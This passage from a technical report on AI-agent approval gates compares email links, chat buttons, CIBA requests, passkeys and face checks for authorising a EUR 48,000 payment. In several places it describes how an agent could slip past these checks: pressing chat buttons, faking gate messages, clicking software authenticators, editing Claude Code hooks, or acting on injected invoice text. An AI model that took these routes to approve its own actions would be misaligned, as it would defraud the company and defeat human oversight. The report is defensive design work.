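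Nordic APIs points out that following the Standard Webhooks specification isn't enough to describe what a particular webhook contains, so the company has to decide what the callback should include about the approver and how the application finds that out. The evidence that the finance manager answered comes from whatever signed the manager in before the button worked. Email links, chat buttons and approval applications differ mainly in how they sign the approver in.

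#### Email links

In an AWS tutorial, the workflow emails the reviewer one link to approve and another to reject. In Serverless Land's *Human in the Loop (AWS CDK)*, a sample design, each link contains the resume token, and opening it runs code that resumes the workflow. The link is the reviewer's only credential, so anyone who obtains the email can approve. That could include a colleague with access to the mailbox, someone the reviewer forwarded the email to, or the agent itself. If the finance manager is the reviewer, an agent that reads invoices from the manager's inbox would also receive the links for approving its own payments.

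Serverless Land's *AWS Lambda durable functions Human-in-the-Loop Approval Workflow* puts a short identifier in the link and keeps the real callback identifier in a database. This protects the payment only if the page behind the link also checks who opened it. The workflow rejects any request that nobody answers within 24 hours.

Software can also open one-click links. Many mail filters visit the links in incoming messages to look for malware, and chat applications fetch pages to build previews. If opening a link is enough to approve a payment, a mail filter could approve it before the manager has seen the email. If the filter opens both the approval and rejection links, whichever request arrives first may decide the outcome. AWS offers single-use links, but these don't help if the filter opens the link first.

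Opening the link should therefore only display the approval request, using an HTTP GET, which should never change anything. To approve or reject the payment, the approver should have to sign in and press a button that sends a separate HTTP POST to the server. The company can test this by having a program fetch every link in an approval email and then checking that the payment is still held.

#### Slack and Teams buttons

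When someone presses a button in Slack or Microsoft Teams, the chat service sends the gate a message that includes the account that pressed it. This is better evidence of who approved the action than possession of a link, because someone had to sign in to the account at some point. But people stay signed in to chat for days or weeks, so the press may show only that someone was using the manager's unlocked laptop. An agent that operates that laptop's desktop or browser could also press the button.

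Anyone in a shared channel may be able to press the approval button on a request posted there. The gate has to look up that person's account identifier in its own list of approvers, rather than rely on channel access or on a display name, which people can often change. The company can test this by having someone who isn't an approver press the button.

If the agent can post in the same channel, it could fake a message from the gate. Approvers are less likely to be fooled if they know that real decisions always take place on the gate's own page.

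#### A dedicated approval application

A dedicated application can require a new sign-in for each serious decision, so the company knows that the approver authenticated just before deciding. It can also show the full approval screen, which a chat message may have to shorten. AWS recommends showing reviewers the supporting documents in the same authenticated interface they use to decide. When reviewers can't reach that interface, AWS suggests temporary links to the documents. Anyone who has such a link can read the documents, so it should expire soon and not allow the user to approve the action.

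| Where the approver answers | What identifies the approver | Who else might be able to answer |
|---|---|---|
| One-click email link | Possession of the link | Anyone or anything that can read the email, including a mail filter |
| Slack or Teams button | A chat account, perhaps signed in weeks ago | Anyone using the manager's open session |
| Dedicated application with a new sign-in | The sign-in method, such as a password and a one-time code | Someone who can pass that sign-in |

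Email and chat are good ways to notify the manager of the EUR 48,000 payment, since people read them anyway. The notice should link to the application, where the manager approves or rejects it. A company might reasonably accept approval through a chat button for an action that is easy to undo, such as restarting a test server.

### Asking the sign-in service for an approval

Many companies already have an identity provider, a service that signs their staff in and may be able to reach their phones. Other software can ask that provider for an approval through Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA), a standard that extends OpenID Connect, itself a widely used sign-in standard. *OpenID Connect Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication Flow* (Fernandez, Walter and colleagues, 2021) removes the step in which ordinary sign-in sends the user's browser to the provider and back, so that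 a person can answer on a different device from the one where the request began.

Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA) can let a customer use a phone to authorise a payment at a shop's terminal. The OpenID Foundation's *Financial-grade API*, a version of CIBA for financial services, gives the similar reason that a payer at a fuel station isn't using their own browser. An approver whose agent works in the background is in much the same position.

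If the approval gate makes the request, CIBA works as follows:

1. The gate proves its own identity to the provider and sends a request that names the approver, for example by email address. It can add a short text called a binding message and the expiry time it would like.
2. The provider immediately returns a random identifier called auth_req_id, along with the request's lifetime. In the specification's sample, the lifetime is 120 seconds.
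3. The provider contacts the approver's phone, authenticates the approver and asks for a decision.
4. The gate receives the result. For an approval, this includes an ID token, a signed statement of who authenticated, and an access token, which is a credential for carrying out the action.
5. The gate checks the result, finds the payment it stored with that auth_req_id, and lets the executor proceed.

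The gate chooses one of three ways of getting the result when it registers with the provider:

| Mode | What the provider sends to the gate's address | What the gate does |
|---|---|---|
| Poll | Nothing | Asks repeatedly, every five seconds unless the provider sets another interval |
| Ping | The auth_req_id only | Collects the result from the provider |
| Push | The complete result, including the tokens | Checks the tokens it has received |

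Poll mode is the simplest because the gate needs no public address. The provider returns a pending response until the manager answers, and it can instruct the gate to poll less often. It returns different error codes for a refusal and an expired request, so the gate can record them separately.

In ping and push modes, the provider proves that its callback is genuine by returning a random value that the gate included in the original request. Unlike a webhook signature, this value doesn't depend on the message's contents. That hardly matters in ping mode, where a forged message could only make the gate ask the provider for a result. In push mode, the message contains the tokens themselves, so the signed ID token also includes the auth_req_id and a hash of the access token, both of which the gate must check. Poll or ping therefore seems better for a payment gate, since push leaves more for its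 developers to get wrong.

The ID token is better evidence than a signed webhook. Providers normally sign it with a private key, so the gate can verify the token but couldn't have forged it. It is still the provider's statement that the manager authenticated, rather than something the manager signed. The gate should check that the token names the approver it asked for. It can also request a sign-in strength, but Fernandez and colleagues let the provider choose the method and report the level it used in the token. A gate that needs a strong method, such as a hardware security key, must reject the approval if that level is too low or missing.

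### What the phone displays

Fernandez and colleagues designed the binding message, such as their sample code W4SCT, to appear on both devices so that the user can see that the request on the phone matches the one on the other screen. Despite its name, it doesn't provide binding in this report's sense, so the gate still has to store the auth_req_id with the action digest.

Some services use the field to describe the request. ConnectID (2026) requires a readable statement of purpose there when an organisation asks for someone's identity details. Auth0, which sells identity services, requires a binding message of at most 64 characters, limited to letters, digits and a few punctuation marks (*User Authorization with CIBA*). The amount and full account number of the EUR 48,000 payment would fit, but with little room to explain that the account on file is different.

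Rich Authorization Requests, published as RFC 9396, solve the space problem. They let the gate send structured details in a field called authorization_details, and the provider can show these on the phone. The types of detail are for the company to define. For the EUR 48,000 payment, the field might contain:

```
[{"type":"invoice_payment","amount":"48000.00","currency":"EUR","payee":"Example Supplies","payee_account":"DE89370400440532013000","account_on_file":"IE29AIBK93115212345678"}]
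```

Auth0 combines CIBA with these requests in its product for AI agents. The agent's backend requests approval, Auth0 notifies the user, and the backend polls until it receives tokens that allow the action. Auth0 contrasts a generic prompt with one such as "Approve payment of $50.00 to ExampleCorp", which is better but still omits the account number. The structured details are optional, so a developer can send only the binding message.

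Auth0 prefers to notify people through its Guardian phone app, where they authenticate and then approve or reject the request. Email is a paid extra that the customer has to turn on. The email link opens a browser, where the user must authenticate before deciding, which makes it much safer than a link that approves the request immediately. Auth0 still considers email less secure than its app because of phishing.

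The approver doesn't have to be the person using the agent. In Auth0's example, a supervisor approves the cancellation of an order that an employee created. For the EUR 48,000 payment, a clerk could run the agent while the finance manager receives the approval request.

The gate should make the CIBA request itself, generate the details from the stored action, and keep the access token away from the agent. In Auth0's design, the agent's backend writes the details and receives the token. If the agent can change the backend's code or read its memory, it could describe one payment and make another, or reuse the token before it expires. MuleSoft, which sells software for connecting business systems, has come closer to the safer arrangement by adding CIBA to its gateway product.

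Sample code also needs testing before anyone relies on it. Auth0's *Secure “Human in the Loop” Interactions for AI Agents* protects a stock-trading tool with a binding message that asks whether the user wants to make the call. The message contains a question mark, which Auth0's reference page doesn't list as an allowed character. Testing would show whether the provider rejects such a message or changes it before display.

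CIBA isn't yet a standard part of how agents connect to tools. Slides from the MCP Dev Summit (2026) include the question of whether it should be part of the Model Context Protocol. For now, a company that wants CIBA has to connect its approval gate to an identity provider itself.

### Repeated requests and number matching

A push notification can make approval too easy. It may arrive while the manager is talking to somebody else, and one tap approves the request and clears the notification. If requests keep coming, the manager may approve one out of habit or just to make them stop, which is known as push fatigue. Attackers exploit this at login by triggering repeated requests for an account whose password they have stolen. An agent that retries after every refusal can have the same effect without any attacker.

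The limits described earlier, on open requests and on retries after a refusal, also reduce the number of notifications. CIBA adds an optional user code, a secret that the user must supply before the provider sends anything to their phone. This stops someone who knows only the manager's email address from triggering notifications. But it suits a customer phoning a bank better than an agent working in the background. Fernandez and colleagues forbid the requesting software to store the code, so the manager would have to enter it for every request.

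Number matching prevents careless approvals more directly. The gate's page shows a number, and the approver must enter it on the phone to approve the action, so tapping without looking isn't enough. The approver should type the number instead of choosing it from a list, because a random choice among three numbers is right a third of the time, while a random two-digit entry is right once in a hundred.

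The binding message is a weaker form of the same idea. The specification recommends that it include something like a random code, so that people can reliably match the two screens. But they don't have to type the code, so a person in a hurry can approve without looking at it. CIBA has no standard field for a number that the approver types, so the company needs to check whether its provider's app supports one.

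At login, the number appears on the screen where the person is signing in. The finance manager has no such screen when an agent proposes a payment overnight, so the gate has to provide one before it sends the push notification:

1. The gate sends an ordinary email or chat notice with a link to the approval page.
2. The manager opens the page, signs in, reads the request and phones the supplier.
3. If satisfied, the manager presses a button to continue. Only then does the gate start the CIBA request and show the number.
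4. The phone shows the amount and account number and asks for the number on the page.
5. The manager enters the number, and the gate receives the approval.

In this order, the manager only gets a push notification moments after asking for one, so an unexpected one is a clear reason to refuse and report it. The CIBA request can expire after two minutes even though the payment can wait until the next day. Refusing should always be easy, so it shouldn't require the number at either stage.

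The extra steps are tolerable for the eight requests a day in the earlier example but would be tedious for 200. They also don't prove that the manager read the account details, because someone can copy a number from the page without looking at the details above it.

Like a one-time code, the number belongs only on the gate's own page, but a convincing fake page could still pass on the number from a real request. The manager would be most likely to notice this from the account number on the phone, if the company has set up the phone to show it.

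## Approving with a passkey or hardware security key

With one-time codes and number matching, the approver can be fooled into typing the digits into a fake page. A passkey gives the approver no code to pass on. It is a private key on a phone, a computer or a hardware security key, and the browser lets it sign only for the website where its owner registered it. If a fraudster copies the approval page to another domain, the browser won't offer the finance manager's passkey there, even if the manager doesn't notice the strange address.

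A passkey can also sign a value calculated from the payment. The gate's developers have to arrange this themselves, because W3C designed WebAuthn, the standard behind passkeys, mainly for logging in.

### How a passkey signs

Suppose the manager has refused the payment to the new account, and the agent now proposes to pay the EUR 48,000 to the account on file. The manager reads the request on the approval page and presses the button to pay. The approval then works as follows:

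1. The gate creates a challenge, a 32-byte value that it has never used before, and sends it to the page.
2. The page passes the challenge to the browser, along with the identifiers of the manager's passkeys and an instruction to verify the user.
3. The browser writes a short text called the client data, which contains the challenge and the page's address. It sends a hash of this text to the authenticator.
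4. The authenticator checks the user, for example with a touch and a PIN, or with a fingerprint.
5. The authenticator writes its own data, which records the website, the check it made and a counter. It signs this data together with the hash of the client data.
6. The page returns the client data, the authenticator's data and the signature to the gate, which verifies them.

The client data might look like this:

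```
{"type":"webauthn.get","challenge":"(43 characters)","origin":"https://approvals.example.com","crossOrigin":false}
```

The authenticator's data is usually only 37 bytes long:

```
Hash of "approvals.example.com"    32 bytes
Flags                              05
Counter                            00 00 01 a7
```

The flags are single bits that record the authenticator's checks, and 05 means it detected a user and verified them. The counter is 423. The authenticator signs 69 bytes, including the 32-byte hash of the client data.

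The browser fills in the page's address, so a script on a fake page can't claim to be running on the real one. W3C's *Web Authentication* (2026) describes the security of the whole process as provided jointly by the browser and the authenticator. A passkey loses some of its protection if other software replaces the browser.

### Putting the payment into the challenge

For a login, the challenge is just a random number. Its signature shows that somebody used this passkey on this site a moment ago. *Passkey Signing* (Delitz, 2026), an article for a company that sells passkey software, points out that the signature proves nothing about a document the person was looking at. If the gate used a login challenge for the EUR 48,000 payment, only its own logs would connect the signature to the payment.

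The gate can make this connection itself by calculating the challenge from the action digest. Yu, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *SUDP*, a proposed protocol for letting agents use secrets they can't see, give a suitable formula. In this report's terms, it is

```
challenge = SHA-256(label + nonce + action digest)
```

where "+" means joining the bytes together. The label is a fixed text that distinguishes these challenges from any that the company calculates for other purposes. The nonce prevents an old signature from fitting next month's identical payment.

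For the payment to the account on file, the gate calculates the action digest from the stored line that ends in IE29AIBK93115212345678 and the tool's name. It adds a new nonce, hashes the result and sends it as the challenge. The manager's security key never receives the account number, but its signature depends on it through a series of hashes:

```
account number → action digest → challenge → client data → signature
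```

Suppose a software fault then changes the stored account number to the thief's. Before paying, the gate recalculates the challenge from the stored payment and the saved nonce. The result no longer matches the challenge in the signed client data, so the gate blocks the payment. Fixing the mismatch requires another signature from the manager's key.

The gate should create the challenge when the manager presses the button, even if the request has been waiting since the day before. In Yu and colleagues' protocol, a nonce lasts only minutes and allows a single attempt, even if verification fails.

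This method works with existing passkeys and browsers, though one developer, replying to the proposal for a new signing feature, called overloading the challenge this way a hack. The main disadvantage is that the signature covers WebAuthn's own data as well as the challenge, so a bank's software or a PDF reader can't verify it directly. This hardly matters for a company's own approval gate, because the company writes the software that checks the signature.

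### What the gate has to check

A valid signature isn't enough, because the signed data may describe something the gate didn't ask for. The gate is the relying party, W3C's term for the service that relies on a passkey, and it should check each of the following:

| Field | What the gate should find |
|---|---|
| Type | "webauthn.get", which marks the use of an existing passkey rather than the registration of a new one |
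| Challenge | The value it recalculates from the stored payment and the unused nonce |
| Origin | The exact address of the approval page |
| Cross-origin | "false"; otherwise another site may have displayed the page inside its own |
| Relying party | The hash of the gate's own domain |
| User presence | On |
| User verification | On |
| Backup flags | A kind of passkey that the company accepts for this action |
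| Counter | Higher than last time, unless the authenticator always reports zero |
| Signature | Valid under the public key enrolled for an approver who may approve this payment |

A counter that doesn't increase may be a sign that somebody has copied the private key. Synced passkeys often don't keep a counter.

If the company registers approval passkeys to example.com, W3C's rules let a page on any of its subdomains, including a neglected marketing site, request a signature. The manager might think they were signing in there while their key signed an approval challenge. Registering the passkeys to approvals.example.com prevents this, and an exact check of the origin adds a second layer of protection.

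WebAuthn Level 3, the latest finished version, also lets a company list other domains where its passkeys work. PPC Land's *WebAuthn Level 3 lets one passkey cover at least five related domains* (2026) describes the benefit for businesses with several websites, but an approval gate doesn't need such a list.

User verification is easy to get wrong because it defaults to "preferred" rather than "required". With the default, a security key with no PIN can return a valid signature after a touch alone. Even a gate that requires verification has to check the user verification flag in the signed response, because faulty or malicious code on the page could have changed the request.

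Besides testing for altered actions and reused approvals, a company can test the gate by requesting a signature from a different company page and by using a key that has no PIN. The gate should refuse both responses.

### What presence and verification mean

User presence means that someone interacted with the authenticator. W3C says this is typically a touch, which doesn't count as user verification because it involves neither a PIN nor a biometric. In W3C's sample data for an older type of security key, the flags are 01, which means presence only. Anyone who picks up such a key can produce the same flags.

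User verification means that the authenticator itself checked the user with a PIN, a password or a biometric. The gate receives the result as a single bit, which is the same whether the manager used a fingerprint or typed a PIN. Recording the action as "approved with a fingerprint" would therefore be unjustified unless the company knows that the device accepts only fingerprints.

When the manager uses a fingerprint, the phone or security key compares it with a copy stored on the device, which is called local biometric unlock. The gate never receives the fingerprint, so the company has no biometric database to steal, as it would if it matched biometrics on a server. But the company has to rely on the device's owner to enrol the right finger. W3C notes that several people may enrol their fingerprints on one device or know its PIN.

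W3C says verification doesn't identify a particular human. It says repeated verifications with one passkey indicate that the same "user" performed them, but that this user may be several people who share the device. If the finance manager's deputy knows the PIN, the gate will attribute the deputy's approvals to the manager. The gate can't detect this, so the company needs a rule against sharing authenticators and an easy way for deputies to get their own.

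W3C says a relying party mustn't count the first verified use of a passkey as an extra factor, because it has no reason yet to trust the person the authenticator verified. Requiring verification at enrolment, when the company is checking the approver's identity anyway, avoids this problem. Yubico, which makes YubiKey security keys, also recommends requiring a PIN or biometric for passkeys used for signing in *Using WebAuthn for Signing*.

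#### Why the signature doesn't prove the manager read anything

The authenticator normally doesn't display the action, so the manager depends on the approval page to see it. W3C gives a phone as an example of an authenticator with a screen, but the phone shows a list of the user's accounts and some information about the website rather than the action.

W3C describes a WebAuthn response as proof of "presence and consent". This overstates what the response proves, because W3C's definition of consent includes reading and understanding the prompt, and a response doesn't show that the user did either. An article excerpted by the FIDO Alliance also overstates the evidence when it describes touching a YubiKey to approve an agent's database change as proof that a human consciously authorised it.

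If the manager's laptop also runs the agent, it seems sensible for them to open the approval page for large payments on their phone and approve there. The agent or malware on the laptop then can't alter what they see. Using the phone only as the authenticator for a page on the laptop doesn't give this protection, because the payment details still appear only on the laptop.

The authenticator's location also affects whether a "touch" shows that a person is present. W3C allows authenticators that consist entirely of software, and some keep their keys on a server. With one of these, the "touch" might be a click in a password manager's window, and an agent that controls the laptop's mouse might be able to make that click. A separate security key needs a physical touch that software can't supply. The company can check whether an agent can approve its own actions by letting a test agent try to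 complete a practice approval while nobody is at the computer.

### Synced passkeys, device-bound passkeys and security keys

A synced passkey's private key can be copied to several of its owner's devices, usually through an account with Apple, Google or a password manager. A device-bound passkey's private key stays on the phone, laptop or security key that created it.

| | Synced passkey | Bound to a phone or laptop | Separate security key |
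|---|---|---|---|
| Can the private key be copied? | Yes, to other devices | No, if the hardware protects it as intended | No, if the hardware protects it as intended |
| What happens after a loss? | The owner restores it on a new device | The owner needs another enrolled authenticator | The owner needs another enrolled authenticator |
| Attestation | Usually none | Available on some devices | Usually available |
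| Highest NIST level | Middle | Highest, if the device meets the other requirements | Highest, if the key meets the other requirements |

Attestation is a signed statement, which the authenticator can supply at registration, about where a passkey comes from. It lets the company accept only certain models of security key, for instance, instead of trusting the approver's description. Yubico also offers enterprise attestation, which can identify an individual key. Its latest firmware supports this for up to 16 relying parties per key, up from two. An ordinary login rarely needs this much detail, but a company that issues two numbered keys to its finance manager can use it to ensure that nobody enrols a third.

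NIST's highest assurance level requires a private key that nobody can export, so synced passkeys can't meet it. They can meet the middle level, and they resist phishing as well as other passkeys do. Syncing adds the risk that someone who takes over the manager's sync account and gets through its recovery process may obtain a copy of the passkey. If that account is a personal one, the company has little control over its security.

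The gate can use the backup flags to distinguish passkeys that can sync from those that can't. One flag shows whether the passkey can sync, which never changes, and the other shows whether it currently has a backup. A verified approval with a backed-up passkey has the flags 1d instead of 05. A company could accept backed-up passkeys for small payments and require 05 from a known model of security key for the EUR 48,000 payment. A security key is less convenient because the manager has to carry it, but eight touches a day isn't much work.

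### A signature over the action itself

W3C published WebAuthn Level 3 as a Recommendation (a finished standard) on 25 August 2026. Level 3 has no feature for signing arbitrary data. According to the blog self issued (2026), the work after Level 3 includes a proposed extension for this purpose. Yubico has proposed the extension for Level 4, and W3C published a first draft of that version on 15 September.

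Lundberg (2024), in *Add "sign" extension*, made the original proposal in May 2024. The authenticator creates a second key pair, separate from the one for logging in, and uses it to sign exactly the data it receives. In the fourth draft, now called previewSign, this works as follows:

1. When the approver registers, the relying party requests a signing key as well as an ordinary passkey. The authenticator keeps the private key and returns the public key.
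2. To obtain a signature, the relying party sends the data, usually a hash of the document, with an identifier for the signing key.
3. The authenticator performs whatever user check applies to that key, and signs the data without adding anything.
4. Anyone with the public key can verify the signature with standard software.

This would suit an approval that outsiders have to verify. A bank without WebAuthn software could check that the finance manager had signed the payment. But signing the data alone leaves out the page's address and the user-verification flag. Delitz explains that the authenticator fixes the touch and PIN requirements when it creates the signing key, and that the key's attestation records them. The gate would therefore need to check the attestation at enrolment. Lundberg's proposal mentions keys that sign unattended, which would be useless as evidence of human approval.

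For a company's internal gate, an ordinary passkey with the action digest in the challenge may therefore be the better choice even once the extension is ready. The signature covers the payment, the address and the flags together.

#### What YubiKey 5.8 adds

Yubico released YubiKey firmware 5.8 on 21 July 2026 and promotes it for approving agents' actions. Biometric Update's *YubiKey 5.8 brings hardware-backed authorization to passkeys* repeats the company's example, in which an automated workflow needs someone to touch the key before it can change a production database. An approval gate could already do this with older security keys by putting the action digest in the challenge.

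The keys are already shipping and support version 2.3 of CTAP, the protocol between a computer and a security key. But Yubico's *5.8 Firmware Specifics* marks the signing extension as a preview that will probably change. Yubico's *Signing Extension Preview* warns developers not to use it in production, and its algorithm identifier is temporary. No stable browser supported the extension in September, according to Delitz, so developers have to use Yubico's own software. Yubico's *YubiKey 5.8 Early Access* recommends the key's older smart-card function for production signing.

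The preview uses Asynchronous Remote Key Generation (ARKG). After one setup, a server can calculate any number of public keys that look unrelated, and the YubiKey can produce the matching private key when it has to sign. This protects people who show a digital identity to many organisations, because those organisations can't compare keys to recognise the same person. A company using an approval gate, however, needs to confirm that the same finance manager signed all of the approvals.

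CTAP 2.3 now lets a computer obtain a long-lived token for listing the passkeys on a key without another PIN entry. The token's permission is read-only, but Yubico also advertises fewer PIN prompts, so a company should confirm that two payments in a row each need their own verification. The firmware also supports Secure Payment Confirmation, the browser payment display described earlier, although Yubico noted in February that browsers didn't yet support it with separate security keys.

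US government bodies and others that require certified cryptography have another reason to wait, because Yubico's certified FIPS series is still on firmware 5.7.4.

### Passkey approval in agent products

IBM describes a joint design with Auth0 and Yubico for its watsonx.ai agents. A policy engine checks each proposed action and lets routine ones proceed. If an action is risky, Auth0 uses CIBA, the out-of-band standard described earlier, to send the approver's device a request such as "Approve $500,000 transfer to Vendor X". The approver reads it and, for the most serious actions, taps a YubiKey.

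IBM says this provides clear proof that a specific, verified person authorised the action. That depends on what the YubiKey signs, which IBM's description doesn't specify. If the tap only logs the approver in to Auth0, the key signs a login challenge, and only Auth0's records link that signature to the transfer. A buyer should ask whether an auditor could recalculate the signed challenge from the transfer details. The sample description also leaves out the account number, as Auth0's own example does.

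HYPR, another identity company, sells AgentPass. According to Biometric Update's *Hypr and Proof bring human authorization controls to AI agent workflows*, agents connect to a company's tools through a gateway that keeps the real credentials and gives agents short-lived tokens for particular tools. Each agent has a human supervisor, who approves sensitive operations with a passkey. The supervisor's role limits which tools the agent can use.

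HYPR also finds coding agents such as Claude Code on employees' computers. It can route and block their traffic on macOS, but on Windows 11 it mostly reports what they do. A company that uses Windows should check that no credentials remain on its computers, because HYPR may be able to report an agent that uses them but not block it. HYPR's published description, like IBM's, doesn't show that the passkey signs the action's details.

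#### A prototype for Claude Code

The developer embesozzi has published a design that lets Claude Code users approve agent actions with a passkey in the terminal. When the agent tries a protected administrative action, a gateway between the agent and its tools checks with a policy service whether the action needs approval. If it does, the gateway returns a WebAuthn challenge. A hook, a small program that Claude Code runs at set moments, passes the challenge to a script on the user's computer. The user approves with a device-bound passkey, and the action proceeds once the server has verified the signature.

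This saves the user from switching to a browser or copying a code, and embesozzi says that each approval applies to one exact operation. But the hook and the script run on the same computer as the agent. An agent with permission to edit files there might be able to change either of them, or the request shown in the terminal. The passkey would still require the user's gesture, but the user could be approving something other than what the terminal showed.

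The design can also weaken phishing resistance, because no browser is involved. If the script writes the client data, the script's author chooses the address in it, so the server's origin check proves much less than usual. The convenience may justify this when restarting a test server, but not when paying EUR 48,000.

### Using the approval to unlock the credential

In all of these designs, software checks the signature and then decides whether to use the company's bank credential, so a fault in that software could let a payment through with no signature. SUDP, the protocol from Yu and colleagues, prevents this for stored credentials by encrypting them so that the software can't use them until an approver responds.

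The service that stores the credential is called the custodian, and it does the work of both the gate and the executor. SUDP relies on a WebAuthn feature called PRF (pseudo-random function), with which an authenticator can calculate a secret value from an input. The same passkey always gives the same value for the same input, and nobody can calculate it without that passkey. A payment then works like this:

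1. The agent proposes an operation, which states the action, who may carry it out, when permission expires and how many times it may run.
2. The custodian sends the operation to the approver's device with a fresh nonce.
3. The device displays the operation. If the approver agrees, a single gesture makes the passkey sign the challenge and calculate the secret value.
4. The device turns the secret value into an unlocking key and sends it to the custodian with the signature, over an encrypted connection that the agent can't read.
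5. The custodian uses up the nonce, checks the expiry time and verifies the signature against the operation.
6. It decrypts the bank credential, makes the payment and returns only the result to the agent.

Someone who stole the custodian's database would get an encrypted credential but not the key to decrypt it. If text in an invoice redirected an agent, the agent could propose any number of payments, but each would need its own approval.

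While a payment is in progress, the custodian holds the decrypted credential in memory, so anyone who can read that memory can steal it. Yu and colleagues define seven security properties, and protection against this theft is the only one that SUDP doesn't provide without special hardware. SUDP also lets an approver authorise unlimited uses until an expiry time, for routine work such as reading an inbox. The custodian then has to keep the unlocking key for that whole period, which weakens the protection.

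SUDP can guarantee that each approval covers one operation only if the approver's device displays the operation completely and accurately, and nothing that affects the outcome is added after the approval. The cryptography does not enforce either condition. A valid grant also doesn't necessarily show that a human approved the operation, because Yu and colleagues allow the authoriser to be another agent. A company that wants human approval has to enrol only people's authenticators.

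Yu and colleagues compare SUDP with ten alternatives, including the common practice of giving the agent a token. They rate none of the ten as fully tying an authorisation to one operation, and two as doing so partly. They chose the criteria and rated their own protocol, so the comparison is better evidence of what SUDP is for than of how it would perform in use. Their published reference implementation adds less than a millisecond to each call, but it is not yet a tested product.

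These designs are at very different stages:

| Design | Status in October 2026 | Does the passkey sign the action? |
|---|---|---|
| WebAuthn Level 3 | Finished standard | Yes, if the gate puts the action digest in the challenge |
| WebAuthn signing extension | Draft, with a preview on YubiKey 5.8 | Yes, directly |
| IBM, Auth0 and Yubico | Vendors' joint design, built from existing products | Not established |
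| HYPR AgentPass | On sale, according to HYPR | Not established |
| Claude Code integration | Working prototype | Yes, according to embesozzi |
| SUDP | Research protocol with a reference implementation | Yes |

No industry standard yet specifies how a passkey should approve an agent's action. Shikiar, the FIDO Alliance's chief executive, has announced a working group to develop one, with chairs from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI. The group's first aim is to give people phishing-resistant ways to authorise what agents do. Until it publishes a standard, two products that advertise passkey approval may have their keys sign quite different data.

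## Approving with a biometric check or proof of personhood

A deputy who knows the PIN of the finance manager's security key can approve payments as the manager, and the approval system won't detect the substitution. A server-side biometric check can usually catch this because it compares the face at the camera with a face the company enrolled. This check is separate from the fingerprint check that unlocks a passkey, in which the fingerprint never leaves the device.

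Vendors also offer proof of personhood for approving agents' actions. The manager and the deputy would both pass, because each is a unique human.

### How a face check decides

At enrolment, someone confirms the manager's identity, a camera photographs the manager's face, and software turns the picture into a template, a list of numbers that describes the face. At approval, the software does the same with a new picture and scores how similar the two lists are. If the score reaches a set threshold, the software reports a match.

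Two pictures of the same face never produce exactly the same numbers, because the light and angle change. Suppose similarity scores run from 0 to 100 and the threshold for a match is 80. A score of 83 passes whether it comes from the manager in poor light or the manager's brother in good light. Accepting the brother is a false match, and rejecting the manager is a false non-match. Raising the threshold reduces false matches but increases false non-matches.

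The NIST guidelines (Temoshok et al.) require a false match rate of 1 in 10,000 or better. The limit used to be 1 in 1,000, according to Biometric Update. The guidelines also recommend a false non-match rate below 5%. At 5%, an approver who answers eight requests a day would fail the first attempt about twice in a working week and usually pass on the second.

The false match limit applies to every demographic group, but the 5% recommendation has no such condition, so a system can meet it while often rejecting people in one group. For example, if a system wrongly rejects 2% of attempts by most approvers but 30% of attempts by a tenth of them, the average is 4.8%. A company should therefore test the system with its own approvers before relying on it.

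### Comparing with one person or with everyone

The payment request already names the finance manager, so the gate needs to compare the new face with only one template. Some systems instead search all the enrolled templates to find out who is at the camera. Every extra template gives a stranger another chance to match somebody:

```
chance of at least one false match = 1 − (1 − false match rate)^templates
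```

| Templates compared | Chance that a stranger matches at least one, at a rate of 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 1 (the finance manager) | 0.01% |
| 20 (all the approvers) | 0.2% |
| 1,000 (all the staff) | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 63% |

These figures treat the comparisons as independent, which isn't quite true of real faces. If a search of 1,000 staff falsely matched a stranger to an employee, that employee most likely couldn't approve payments, but a gate that checked only whether the face matched any employee would still release the money. The gate should therefore get the approver's name from its own records and compare the face with that person's template alone. The company can test this by having another enrolled employee try to answer a request sent to the manager.

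Repeated attempts raise the risk too. Temoshok and colleagues allow five failures in a row, or ten if the system has adequate liveness detection. After that, the system must wait at least 30 seconds before each further attempt and switch off biometric authentication after 50 failures, or 100 with liveness detection. If attempts were independent, a stranger who made 100 of them would have about a 1% chance of being accepted. The real chance is probably lower, since the same face tends to get similar scores each time.

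### Liveness and injected samples

The 1 in 10,000 limit applies to impostors who show their own face, but anyone can copy the manager's face from a photograph. A liveness check looks for signs that a living person is in front of the camera, rather than a picture, a screen or a mask. Some systems light the face with an unpredictable sequence of colours, so an old recording shows the wrong ones.

NIST requires this kind of check for faces, recommends it for fingerprints and irises, and forbids matching by voice. According to Temoshok and colleagues, testing should show that fewer than 7% of fakes presented to the sensor succeed. That standard is much weaker than 1 in 10,000, which helps explain why they allow biometrics only in combination with a physical authenticator. A face match could therefore qualify only when combined with a device such as the manager's security key.

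In an injection attack, software bypasses the camera and feeds the system a recorded or synthetic video as if it had just been captured. A recording of the real manager may look live because it shows a living person, so the system needs evidence of where the video came from. If a server does the matching, NIST requires it to authenticate the camera or device before the capture and to receive the picture over a protected connection.

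An agent that operates the manager's laptop may also control the software between the webcam and the approval page, so the biometric check should run on a phone or other device that the agent can't reach.

Defences against injection now undergo some independent testing. iProov (2025), which sells face verification, reports that its technology passed an accredited laboratory's test against a European specification, CEN/TS 18099, at the "high" level. According to an article excerpted by the FIDO Alliance, the specification will be the starting point for an international standard. Biometric Update's *Kantara updates digital identity certification criteria for latest NIST revision* reports that the Kantara Initiative, which certifies identity services, has added injection detection to its criteria. A buyer can ask a vendor which version of its product the laboratory tested and on what devices.

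NIST still prefers the comparison to happen on the user's own device, because attackers could target many people at once through a central system. A central check lets the company control whose face it enrols. However, the company must then protect a store of face templates, and a manager whose template leaks can't change their face as they would a password.

### Why a face match is not an approval

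A phone's front camera can capture the manager's face while they read a message, so Temoshok and colleagues say that a face capture doesn't necessarily show even an intention to authenticate. In such cases, the system must provide an explicit step, such as tapping a button. Unlocking the phone doesn't normally count either, because NIST treats it as a separate operation.

At an approval gate, the camera should start only after the manager presses the button to pay. To test this, the manager can open the request and look at the camera without pressing anything. The payment should stay on hold.

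NIST also requires a non-biometric alternative for every user. A face check may fail because of an injury, a face covering or a broken camera, and some people will object to it. Gervais argues that the alternative's controls must also suit the action being approved. An emailed approval link would be too weak, for example, but a security key with a PIN would be suitable, perhaps with a second approver for large payments.

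Like any other approval, even a deliberate face check must be bound to one action. *An AI agent’s biometric approval needs an expiration clock* (Tsipursky) gives the example of an agent that changes an order's quantity and delivery address two minutes after an employee approved it.

### iProov's approval service

iProov published the Human Approval and Presence Specification (HAPS) in September 2026 to tie an approval to one action. The specification is open and experimental, and companies can use it with other kinds of evidence than a face.

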